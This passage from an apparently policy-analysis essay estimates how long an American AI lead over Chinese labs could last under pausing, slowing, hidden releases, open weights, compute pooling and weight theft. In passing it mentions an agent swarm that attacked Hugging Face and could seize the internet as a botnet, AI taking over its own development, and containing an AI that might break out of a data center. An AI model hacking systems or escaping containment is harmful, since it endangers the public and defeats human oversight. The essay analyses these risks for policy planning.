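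g could also be higher than 1. Chinese labs might speed up if their own AI agents became good enough to do much of the research, or if Beijing let in the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. With a four-month lag and a g of 2, the wait is two months.

The formula also overstates the wait if the follower can keep copying what is already public. Suppose the merged project's best model is eight months ahead of the Chinese lab's, and its best public model is four months ahead. The Chinese lab covers the first four months of the gap at full pace and the other four at half pace, which takes eight months. The total wait is 12 months instead of the 16 the formula gives. If the project had released everything, the wait would be eight months.

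OpenAI and Anthropic have kept some models back for about four to seven months after training, so a project could realistically hide its models for four months. A year is therefore a reasonable rough estimate of the lead a well-guarded project could have over Chinese labs. A project that published as it went would lead only by the lag itself.

Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but wants slower progress, including speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely. To estimate how long the lag would last if the leader slowed down, suppose half of the Chinese lab's usual pace comes from its own work and the other half rises and falls with American progress. If the merged project drops to half speed, the Chinese lab drops to three-quarters. It then gains a quarter of a month on the project every month and closes an eight-month lag in 32 months.

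A slowdown would last twice as long as a complete pause on the same assumptions. But the project would make 16 months of ordinary progress in that time and might cross the critical level. Slowing down lengthens the time before a Chinese lab catches up, while a pause gives the project time before its own attempt to cross that level.

One rule that Lifland and colleagues suggest would also use up the American advantage. Companies could use a model for AI research only some months, perhaps nine, after it finished training. The best Chinese models are probably about seven to 12 months behind, counting from the end of training and so including the months that American developers hold models back. American and Chinese researchers would then have AI assistants of roughly equal quality, and the Americans would only have more of them.

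### Dangerous skills and unseen models

A single lag figure also doesn't show which capabilities a lead covers, how large it is in each or how long it will last, as *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks. The lag in hacking is a better guide to the first critical attempts than the average. It was mostly four to seven months in 2026, but Z.ai's quick gains showed how fast it can shrink. A merged project that based its schedule on the average could misjudge its lead in hacking.

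Amodei worried in September that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Adding the hacking lag would put a Chinese system of similar strength somewhere between the summer of 2027 and the spring of 2028. The range is wide because it combines his guess with a lag measured on a few tests. The same calculation isn't possible for biology, which has no usable lag estimate.

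Unreleased models on either side can make the gap larger or smaller than release dates suggest. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum post from the spring of 2026, puts Kimi K2.6 less than two months behind Claude Opus 4.6 by release date. But Anthropic already had Claude Mythos Preview in February, and the post's author guesses that Moonshot released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. Counting Mythos, the author estimates a gap of about six months. A merged project would know about its own unreleased models and could plan around the lead they gave it.

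A merged project would know much less about Chinese labs' progress. A Chinese lab that stopped publishing would look as if it had stalled, and a merger might give Chinese labs more reason to hide their progress from a single government-backed rival. The project would then be relying on an estimate made from public models while it waited, without knowing whether a stronger Chinese model already existed.

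mtslive thinks that American labs could slow the public release of new capabilities without slowing their internal work nearly as much, which would leave Chinese labs with less to copy and keep the American lead. That would lengthen the lag, but it wouldn't reduce the danger from critical attempts inside the project, which don't wait for a public release.

### Many hands and one target

Open weights could lead to many critical attempts, whereas the four-step argument treats the Chinese attempt as a single event. Moonshot publicly released Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, according to the Council on Foreign Relations interview that week. Anyone with enough rented chips could then run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards, and Moonshot couldn't take it back. If a future open-weight model were so dangerous that running it counted as a critical attempt, there could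 be hundreds of attempts within days.

K3's size limits this somewhat, because few people can afford the servers. Open weights also help a rival government, whose testers can examine a Chinese model closely as soon as it comes out, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 and K3. But testers can only examine a model after its release, when it is too late to prevent anyone from using it.

American companies also publish model weights. On December 3, Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind the frontier. A merger that left out such models would reduce the number of American attempts by less than it appeared to, while including them would require stopping companies from publishing their weights.

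Merging American and allied projects could also lead China to concentrate its own AI work. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China's total computing power matters less than whether it can put enough of it in one lab. The 20,000 chips that Moonshot reportedly used for K3 were about 1 percent of the computing power China had at the end of 2025. If Beijing responded to an American merger by giving one lab even a tenth of the country's total, that lab would have about nine times as much as Moonshot's cluster. The lag would probably shrink, although fewer Chinese labs would be trying to build frontier models.

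Parrack considers the case in which China pools its compute and the United States can't. An American merger would solve that problem, but it would also make China more likely to pool its compute.

Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can distill the models, steal their weights or copy the secrets behind them, and says the labs aren't on track to protect themselves against a state. In the formula, L becomes zero if the project's best model is stolen, so the wait is zero whatever the value of g.

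Merging the projects would make a single break-in more damaging, because a thief would get every company's best ideas instead of one company's methods. Including allies would also give thieves more ways in, through staff, officials and data centers in several countries.

Guarding one project may still be easier than guarding five, particularly with a government's help. Alexander points out that safety rules and protection against spies often require the same measures, since a data center that an AI can't break out of is also harder to break into. Pacing would give the labs time to build these defenses. If the merged project had a year's lead, securing its weights would be one of the first uses for that time, because a theft could end the lead.

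A chip shortage would limit how many copies of a stolen model China could run, but it would do little to prevent a critical attempt, for which one copy might be enough.
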